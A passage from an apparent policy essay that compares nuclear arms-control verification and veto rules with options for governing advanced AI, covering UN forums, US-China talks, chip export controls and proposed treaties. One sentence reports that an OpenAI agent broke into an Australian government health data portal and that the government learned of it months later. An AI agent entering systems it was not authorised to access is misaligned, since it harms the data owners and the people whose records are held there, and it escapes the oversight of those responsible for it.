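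The START treaties had joint commissions, but these could decide only by consensus, so each of the two members had a veto over how to interpret the treaty. That veto could not protect a violator, because the other side could stop sharing data, turn away inspectors or leave the treaty without the commission's permission. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 without a vote, and did the same with the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

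The last of these treaties, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads from 2018. Inspections paused during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia formally halted them in August 2022. Wasil and colleagues report that the State Department accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023, and that President Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Washington then revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could send inspectors to verify this.

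New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had already used the single extension it allowed and had no successor ready. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead. For the first time since START I took effect in 1994, no treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

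This design left each great power free to stop cooperating partway through, and Russia stopped the inspections while the treaty was still in force. Even so, the design worked for decades. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest American-Russian verification systems, which detected the few known serious violations. This record cannot prove that the systems caught everything, because an undetected violation would not appear in it.

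The design is also much weaker where outsiders cannot see what a treaty forbids. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors either, and a state with a complaint can take it to the Security Council. But while a missile silo is visible from orbit, a biological weapons laboratory may look like a vaccine plant even to a visitor. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of the convention until defectors exposed it. When other members later proposed a verification system, the United States rejected it, partly to protect its companies' commercial secrets, as Wasil and colleagues note.

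### A board without a veto and a Council with one

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the closest body to the control agency that the Commission planned, though it does not own mines or reactors. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civil uses to weapons. Wasil and colleagues describe a board of 35 governors, 13 from countries with advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected for two-year terms. No governor has a veto. Most decisions, including a finding that a state has broken its obligations, need only a simple majority of those voting.

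The IAEA cannot impose trade sanctions or use force. Under its statute, quoted in ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the board "shall report" non-compliance to the members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Council then decides what to do under its ordinary rules, so a permanent member can still veto punishment, though it can no longer block an official finding that a state has broken the rules.

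Acheson would probably have thought this a reasonable bargain, since he had cared more about prompt reports of violations than about the veto. It also avoided the hardest case he and Baruch had argued about, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the five permanent members keep their nuclear weapons. The IAEA has therefore never had to report one of them for building bombs. The great powers joined mainly because the treaty required little of them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

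The original inspection system had much the same gap as the Soviet proposal of 1947. Baker writes that it concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and after the Gulf War of 1991 governments drew up an additional agreement that makes it much easier to investigate undeclared sites. But each state chooses whether to accept it, and inspectors still need the host government's cooperation to enter.

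In 2006 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. Russia and China voted for the referral. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work, then imposed sanctions when it did not. Leaving findings to the board and enforcement to the Council worked that time because the permanent members agreed.

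On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, over uranium traces at undeclared sites that the agency had been investigating for years. It did not report the breach to the Council until September 2026. According to ABP Live, the board put off the decision three times in between. No state could veto the report, so the delay was the governors' choice. The statute says the board "shall" report a breach but evidently sets no deadline.

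Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the finding, and the United States soon joined. The finding probably did not cause the attack, which must have taken more than a day to prepare. Still, the two governments used force without waiting for a Council vote, much as Acheson had expected states to do. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls the strikes illegal.

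The strikes also deprived the agency of much of its information. Iran suspended cooperation and has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, including its three enrichment plants. Before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters story in the Straits Times, says this would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but cannot verify this.

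On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The resolution cites the June 2025 finding of non-compliance and a separate text from June 2026 that told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium, although the Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026. China, Russia and Iran issued a joint statement saying the referral had no legal basis. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

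Vaez was right that the referral was unlikely to produce new sanctions, but it did put the dispute before the Council. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked there for immediate access in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By mid-November inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The agency reported that month that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

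Iran's ambassador to the agency said in September that the military strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. At the November board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that there was no technical obstacle and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (The Times of Israel, *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*, 2026). Iran may be hiding material, but because it is at war with the United States, it also has reason to fear what inspectors would reveal about the sites that survived. The board's majority can condemn Iran's refusal but cannot establish whether Iran is hiding material.

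### Inspections that a majority must stop or approve

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives every member the right to demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the inspection goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. That requires three-quarters of all 41 Council members to agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

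The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which also covers underground tests, has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead only if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote for it (CTBTO, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 2022). The request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or from a state's national technical means.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty of 1996 |
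|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | 41 | 51 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to approve it |
| Result if too few members vote | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| The two states concerned | Neither takes part in the decision | Both may speak but not vote |

Abstentions show how much the default matters. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Executive Council, the chemical weapons rule leaves 39 members who can vote, and 31 must vote against an inspection to stop it. Nine abstentions are therefore enough for it to go ahead. The test-ban rule leaves 49 members who can vote, and 30 must approve an inspection, so 20 abstentions are enough to block it. A great power accused of cheating could probably find 20 governments that would rather not offend it, but it would have much more trouble persuading 31 to vote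 openly that the accusation was an abuse.

The test-ban treaty requires 30 votes to start an inspection, which is halfway between a simple majority, 26, and two-thirds, 34. Once inspectors are in the country, the default is for the inspection to continue. They report on their progress within 25 days, and the inspection then goes on unless a majority of all the members, at least 26, votes to end it. Inspectors need 26 votes in favour to drill for samples or stay longer than 60 days. The five nuclear powers bargained with one another over significant parts of the verification system, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997).

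Both treaties prevent any single state from vetoing the decision to send inspectors, but neither can force a state to let them in. Each also lets the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, so an inspection may turn into a negotiation over which rooms inspectors can enter. The United States went further in its 1998 law implementing the chemical weapons treaty, which lets the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The treaty has no such exception, and American negotiators had accepted inspections "anywhere".

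No state demanded a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether a great power would comply with one. The right to demand one may still have discouraged some cheating. But governments that suspected cheating may also have held back for fear of revealing intelligence, provoking a demand in return or accusing someone wrongly.

The convention's members also used majority voting in the case of Syria. A joint investigation by the UN and the convention's organisation had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed Security Council resolutions to renew the investigation. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let their own organisation identify those responsible, a decision that Russia opposed but could not veto.

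The new investigators also found Syria responsible for attacks. According to HSToday, a security news site, the Executive Council then concluded that Syria must have failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons, and told it to correct this. Syria did not comply, and in 2021 the members suspended some of its rights, including its vote. A majority could impose this penalty, though it was small compared with the offence. Sanctions that every UN member had to apply would have required the Security Council, where Russia still had its veto.

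A more basic problem is that the test-ban treaty has not entered into force. Article XIV requires 44 named states with nuclear reactors to ratify it first. Nine of those ratifications are missing, and any one of the nine states can keep the treaty out of force for everyone. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying; India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

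India had already tried to stop the text in 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. Australia took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Supporters could bypass India's objection this way, but they could not make India join.

The monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force. Baker describes about 300 stations that listen for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. They can identify a suspicious event, but there is no Executive Council to vote on sending inspectors. Negotiators wrote rules that stop a single state from blocking an inspection, but they also let any one of 44 states keep the treaty from taking effect.

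Negotiators had a reason to make the test ban depend on ratification by particular states. A state may be willing to join only if it is sure that its rivals will be bound too, and a ban without India or China might have seemed worthless to their rivals. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead required ratification by any 65 states. It took effect without several important countries, most of which joined later.

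### Reversing the veto on Iran sanctions

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In return, the Security Council would end the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but under the normal rules Russia or China could have vetoed any resolution to do so.

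The Security Council dealt with the veto in Resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015. *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) describes the procedure, which became known as "snapback". A participant in the agreement notifies the Council that it believes another participant is in significant breach. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. Unless the Council passes the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

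The resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted needs the usual nine votes in the Security Council and no veto, and the sanctions return if it fails. Suppose that France accuses Iran and the other fourteen members all think the accusation is wrong. France can still restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution. A Russian veto would have the same effect, so Russia cannot use its veto to protect Iran. Seven abstentions would also restore the sanctions, because the resolution would then have at most eight votes.

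Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". The Charter's voting rule was the same, but the Council had changed what it voted on and what would happen if it could not agree. Resolution 2231 used the same method for Iran's purchases of nuclear-related goods. A recommendation from the agreement's joint commission took effect after five working days unless the Council passed a resolution rejecting it, which any permanent member could veto (Sievers and Daws, 2016, *Security Council establishes a mechanism for tasks related to the Iran JCPOA*).

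Russia and China had to consent to snapback in 2015. This was easier because it would restore only sanctions they had already voted for, and because the procedure would expire with the rest of the resolution on 18 October 2025 if nobody used it. Agreeing also allowed the existing sanctions to end, whereas without a deal the United States could have vetoed any resolution to lift them. A similar procedure would be much harder to negotiate for penalties that no permanent member had yet accepted.

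The first attempt to use the snapback mechanism failed because governments disagreed about who was entitled to use it. President Trump had withdrawn the United States from the nuclear agreement in 2018, but in August 2020 his administration notified the Council of Iranian breaches, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members disputed this, including Britain and France, and the Council's president declined to act. The United States declared that the sanctions were back in force, but almost all other governments continued to act as if they were not.

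Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the agreement, gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained. The resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported that the Council voted down a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month delay a week later. The 30 days ended at midnight GMT, which was the evening of 27 September in New York.

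The snapback mechanism had worked as intended, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. According to United Nations transcripts, Russia argued that nobody had validly invoked snapback and that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, taking the subject off the Council's agenda. Britain replied, according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation* record, that the process had finished on 28 September and that six earlier sanctions resolutions were again in force. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) found the Council still divided along these lines.

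The text of Resolution 2231 favours Britain. Snapback requires a notification from a participant that "believes" there has been a significant breach, and the three European governments were participants. The 30 days ran out three weeks before the expiry date. Russia and China could argue that the Europeans had broken the agreement themselves or skipped steps in its dispute procedure, but the resolution does not clearly make snapback depend on either point. No court had authority to settle the matter, and a ruling might not have changed Russian or Chinese conduct.

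Russia and China could still obstruct enforcement of the sanctions. The old resolutions provided for a committee to supervise the sanctions and a panel of experts to investigate violations. In March 2026 the two countries tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee and lost by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The question was procedural, so they had no veto. But the Council's members choose committee chairs by agreement, and they had not agreed on one for the Iran committee. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported in September that the committee existed but was largely paralysed. Russia and China had also rejected eight candidates for the panel in April.

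On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favor, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the resolution. The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts would have "shined the light" on forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). VOA, the American government's broadcaster, alleged in an editorial that Russia had itself broken the restored sanctions by buying Iranian missiles and supplying attack helicopters, which, if true, means Russia vetoed an investigation of its own conduct.

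Snapback removed the veto over the legal return of sanctions, which was more than Baruch had achieved. It left the veto over new measures in place, and it could not make Russia or China obey the restored sanctions. Governments that accept the European position can freeze Iranian assets and stop arms shipments, but Iran can still trade with those that do not. In a December 2026 letter, reported in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026), Iran told the Secretary-General that he no longer had any authority even to report on the resolution.

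### The end of the North Korea panel

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. The Security Council had imposed sanctions from 2006 because of North Korea's nuclear programme, and since 2009 the panel had reported on how governments and companies evaded them. Thirteen members voted to renew the panel for another year and China abstained, but because of Russia's veto the mandate ended a month later.

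The sanctions themselves remained in force. They have no expiry date, so the Council can remove them only by passing a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The panel's mandate expired every year unless the Council renewed it. Russia could therefore end the monitoring with one vote, but not the sanctions. If the Council had created the panel to continue until a resolution abolished it, the Western veto would have protected the panel too.

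After the Iran vote in 2026, Britain compared the case with that of the North Korea panel. Russia had more to block in the earlier case, because the North Korea panel had a staff and had produced reports for fourteen years, while the Iran panel had existed only formally since snapback. The British delegate also accused Russia of using North Korean ballistic missiles in Ukraine. By her account, Russia had an interest in stopping both panels from reporting on its suppliers.

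In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a team outside the UN to monitor the North Korea sanctions. France was considering how to enforce the Iran sanctions after the September veto, and the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentions a similar team as one possibility. Such a team could publish evidence without Russian or Chinese consent. However, it would lack the UN panel's claim to impartiality, and governments that wanted to ignore its findings could point out that all its members were on the same side of the dispute.

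## Which states can block an agreement on advanced AI

The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, during the General Assembly's high-level week. France convened the meeting, and the speakers included Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), both men wanted governments to set safeguards through the Council and to keep the technology's power from becoming concentrated in one company or country.

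Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control. These requests left open who would run the tests and what would happen to a state that refused them.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", using the Trump administration's preferred word for advanced AI. He advised other countries to pass their own laws, as the United States would. Yeni Safak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* describes this as a rejection of any international oversight, but the words it quotes don't go that far. Kratsios objected to global governance and to international dialogue that drifted towards it. Two days later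 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China.

Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He criticised unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony" and pressing other countries to join their technology blocs. He also wanted more open-source models and public oversight of technology companies. A government can provide that oversight on its own, however, and press accounts of the speech mention no offer to let foreigners test Chinese models.

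Among the permanent members, Britain and France most openly favoured international rules. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that governments could not ignore the companies' warnings "because they are right". Jean-Noël Barrot, his French counterpart, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said that the international community had to regulate AI as it had the atom. Liberia, an elected member, argued that the Council should deal with any technology that affects war and sovereignty, though its ambassador warned against both too much regulation and too little.

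None of these speeches committed a government to anything. To turn them into obligations, governments would need a forum that can make binding decisions or a treaty that the important states are willing to sign.

### What each forum can decide

| Forum | Who can block a decision | Would the decision bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Any permanent member | Yes, if the Council words it as an order |
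| General Assembly | No single state | No |
| Global Dialogue and scientific panel | No single state | No, they discuss and report |
| UN research institute's forum on military AI | No state has a veto | No, its guidelines are voluntary |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Any participating state | Only through a treaty, and only its parties |
| US-China dialogue | Either government | Only if both accept a binding agreement |
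| G20 | Any member can withhold its agreement | No |

The Security Council could bind every UN member without asking each one to sign, but the United States can veto its resolutions. The threat of a veto can also weaken a resolution before any vote takes place. Suppose Britain and France draft a resolution that orders all states to test their most advanced models before release, and the United States threatens to veto it. The sponsors could change "orders" to "encourages", and the United States might then abstain. The resolution would pass without requiring any state to test its models.

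The United States has already lost a vote on AI in the UN General Assembly. In 2025 the Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The United States could not stop the panel, which published a preliminary report at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

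The Assembly asked the panel for findings that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, and limited both the panel and the Dialogue to civilian uses of AI. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, see the two bodies as evidence of growing international agreement on an approach based on human rights. The February vote supports this view for most governments, but the United States, which has the leading AI companies, was one of the two countries that voted no.

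In October 2026, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research announced a separate forum for military AI as part of a new centre on AI, peace and security. Robin Geiss, the institute's head, said that all five permanent members had helped to fund the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). This shows some shared interest, but a government can pay for research without accepting any limit on its armed forces. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. A companion project will write "practical, voluntary guidelines" for companies that supply military AI. Because the guidelines are voluntary, a state that dislikes them can ignore them instead of blocking them.

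Governments have gone further in talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. A group of government experts has discussed these weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The group and the convention's conferences decide by consensus, so Russia, India or the United States can each block a text that every other state accepts. All three were among the states that resisted opening treaty negotiations at the December 2021 review conference, which agreed only to more discussion. The experts have since worked on elements of a possible agreement for the next review conference, in late 2026.

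Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could take the subject to the General Assembly and open negotiations by majority vote. Governments did this for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also attract mainly states that do not build them.

Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Miliband promised to make control of AI central to its discussions and to seek a single set of global standards. The presidency lets Britain set the agenda, but G20 declarations have no legal force and members normally adopt them by consensus. Members can still issue a declaration when one of them objects, as most did at Johannesburg in November 2025, when the United States boycotted the summit. A declaration on AI standards issued without the United States would lack the support of the government with the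 most influence over OpenAI and Anthropic.

Members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) also discussed the safe use of AI in November 2026. Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of its officials' meeting, said they had reached an "important consensus", according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. APEC's commitments are also voluntary.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

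The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have begun to talk directly about governing AI. Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that they would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first round in the United States in September. After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments published similar accounts of what they had agreed.

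ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the U.S. and Chinese texts, in which the governments promise a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called it "AI" and said "in November 2026".

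The Chinese foreign ministry would not give a date for the China-US dialogue on AI when reporters asked on 8 October. By mid-November the two sides had settled on the 27th, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN. Announcing a date does not show that the officials met or agreed on anything. There is better evidence of what Trump and Xi discussed when they met at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November.

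At his meeting with Trump, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also gave a narrower version, that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

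The two versions could differ if an officer ordered an attack using drones that choose their own targets. The narrower version might allow this, because a person launched the operation, but the broader one probably would not. The leaders left no agreed wording to settle the question. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement released after the talks. By contrast, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

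The incident channel is closer to a commitment, because both governments have announced it in writing, but they have yet to decide how it will work. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would sit at each end of the line. A stolen model, a cyberattack and a market crash might all qualify. The article also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government could assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

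A government can report an accident only if it knows about it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States and China would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The two countries would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. A case in Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal, already shows the need for such rules. The Australian government said it was informed only months later, according to a headline in The News International.

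Either side could also leave a call unanswered. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Triolo thought an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods but would last only if both sides could protect the sensitive information they shared.

Bessent expected the November talks to cover good practice in evaluating and testing advanced models before release. This overlaps with what Amodei requested at the UN, but two governments can compare testing methods without giving each other access to their models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the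 foreseeable future".

Trump's position leaves room for some rules. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if the regulations he wants are national laws or a deal with Beijing, but he has not publicly said which limits he would accept.

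Much of this depends on the two presidents. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump told Xi the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office. A formal treaty would need the Senate's consent, and 34 of its 100 members could block it. Trump could make an executive agreement without the Senate, but a later president could abandon it more easily. Xi faces no comparable obstacle at home, though he has to consider whether an American promise will outlast Trump's presidency.

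### Who controls the models, chips and data centres

A forum's voting rules matter only to states that use the forum. An agreement on advanced AI also needs the participation of the states where companies build the models, make the chips and run the data centres, and these are not always the states with the most power at the UN.

| State | Main hold over advanced AI | Formal power at the UN |
|---|---|---|
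| United States | Leading model companies, chip designers, largest share of AI data centres | Security Council veto |
| China | The closest rival models, a growing chip industry, minerals used in chips | Security Council veto |
| Taiwan | Factories that make most of the most advanced chips | None, as it is not a member |
| Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Chipmaking machines, materials and memory chips | A vote in the General Assembly |
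| Britain and France | Important laboratories, but far less computing power | Security Council veto |
| Russia | A minor role in frontier models and advanced chips | Security Council veto |

Russia could veto a UN Security Council resolution on AI or block a text in the autonomous weapons talks. But if the United States and China agreed on limits for frontier models outside those forums, their agreement would cover nearly all frontier development without Russia, at least at first. Taiwan cannot vote on a UN resolution, and most governments would not accept it as a state party to a treaty, but the treaty's members would need its cooperation to control the supply of advanced chips.

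Either the United States or China could defeat a worldwide limit by staying out. An agreement without the United States would not cover the companies that lead the field, and Washington would be unlikely to restrain its own companies if China did not join. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. McGuire thought China was close enough behind to believe it could catch up. A government in that position has reason to suspect that a limit would make its rival's lead permanent.

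Washington can also restrict Chinese AI without China's consent, because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is an American company. The best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The American government therefore now has a say in what goes into any large data centres those five countries host.

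The chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Exporters have to obey it, but the September agreement between the two presidents does not require AI companies to do anything. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

China can also exert pressure through trade. It has restricted exports of rare earths, and it banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics and weapons. It then suspended that ban as part of a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the suspension was due to expire earlier, in late November. Each government can therefore hurt the other's technology industry without any international body's approval, and either might want an end to these restrictions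 in return for accepting limits on AI.

American control over chips is incomplete and may weaken. The American government is investigating possible chip smuggling, and Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was "probably many years behind", though he had an interest in saying that the restrictions worked. If Chinese companies close the gap, Washington will be much less able to slow them down alone and will need Beijing's agreement more.

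The United States is also organising its partners. In November it signed a declaration in San Francisco with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories promised to protect the goods, software and knowledge that AI depends on, and plan joint working groups, according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). They include important suppliers and several countries that want to build data centres, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, whose company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The declaration sets up a framework for cooperation, but each government will still have to decide which exports to restrict.

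China's foreign ministry criticised the declaration as an exclusive "small circle", much as Fu had criticised technology blocs at the UN. China's preference for open-source models gives it another way to weaken an agreement it does not join. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone with enough computing power can copy and run the model, including people in countries that have signed the agreement.

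## What carries over from nuclear control to advanced AI

An agreement on advanced AI could fail at any of the four points where one power could have stopped the Baruch Plan: joining, inspection, moving between stages, or punishment. Researchers who design such agreements often start from nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found nuclear models especially common in proposals about catastrophic risks and international security.

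### From a worldwide halt to a hotline

The most ambitious recent draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) could lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Companies could keep using existing models.

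The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be banned, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times as many.

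Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. If each founder had one vote, each would in effect have a veto, because neither could outvote the other. The Council could later admit other states with power over AI, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the Council small because an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent.

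Other proposals would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2023 Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested an authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported an agency of this kind, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which is a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development. The draft borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, and from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for every member, including the great powers.

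Altman and his colleagues did not propose a voting rule. If the new agency's board followed the IAEA's rules, a majority could find that an American laboratory had broken the agreement, and the United States could then veto any punishment at the Security Council. The IAEA has avoided that problem, but an AI agency would face it from the start because the two countries it most needed to inspect would both have vetoes.

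In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed something much narrower. Both had taken part in a US-China dialogue on AI and national security that began in 2019. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of what the two governments could do. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* mentions no inspectors, votes or penalties, though its headline suggests something like an inspectorate. Neither government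 has endorsed the proposals.

| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Agency on the IAEA's model | Sisson and Jiang's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Executive Council, at first the United States and China | A board, by majority vote | Each government for itself |
| Who inspects | International inspectors, and each state's own intelligence services | The agency's staff | No inspectors proposed |
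| What triggers a response | Evidence of work towards superintelligence | The board's finding of a breach | An incident that might look like an attack |
| If the United States or China refuses | Other states can use sanctions or disrupt the work | The Security Council takes it up, subject to the veto | No penalty proposed |

### Who would have to join

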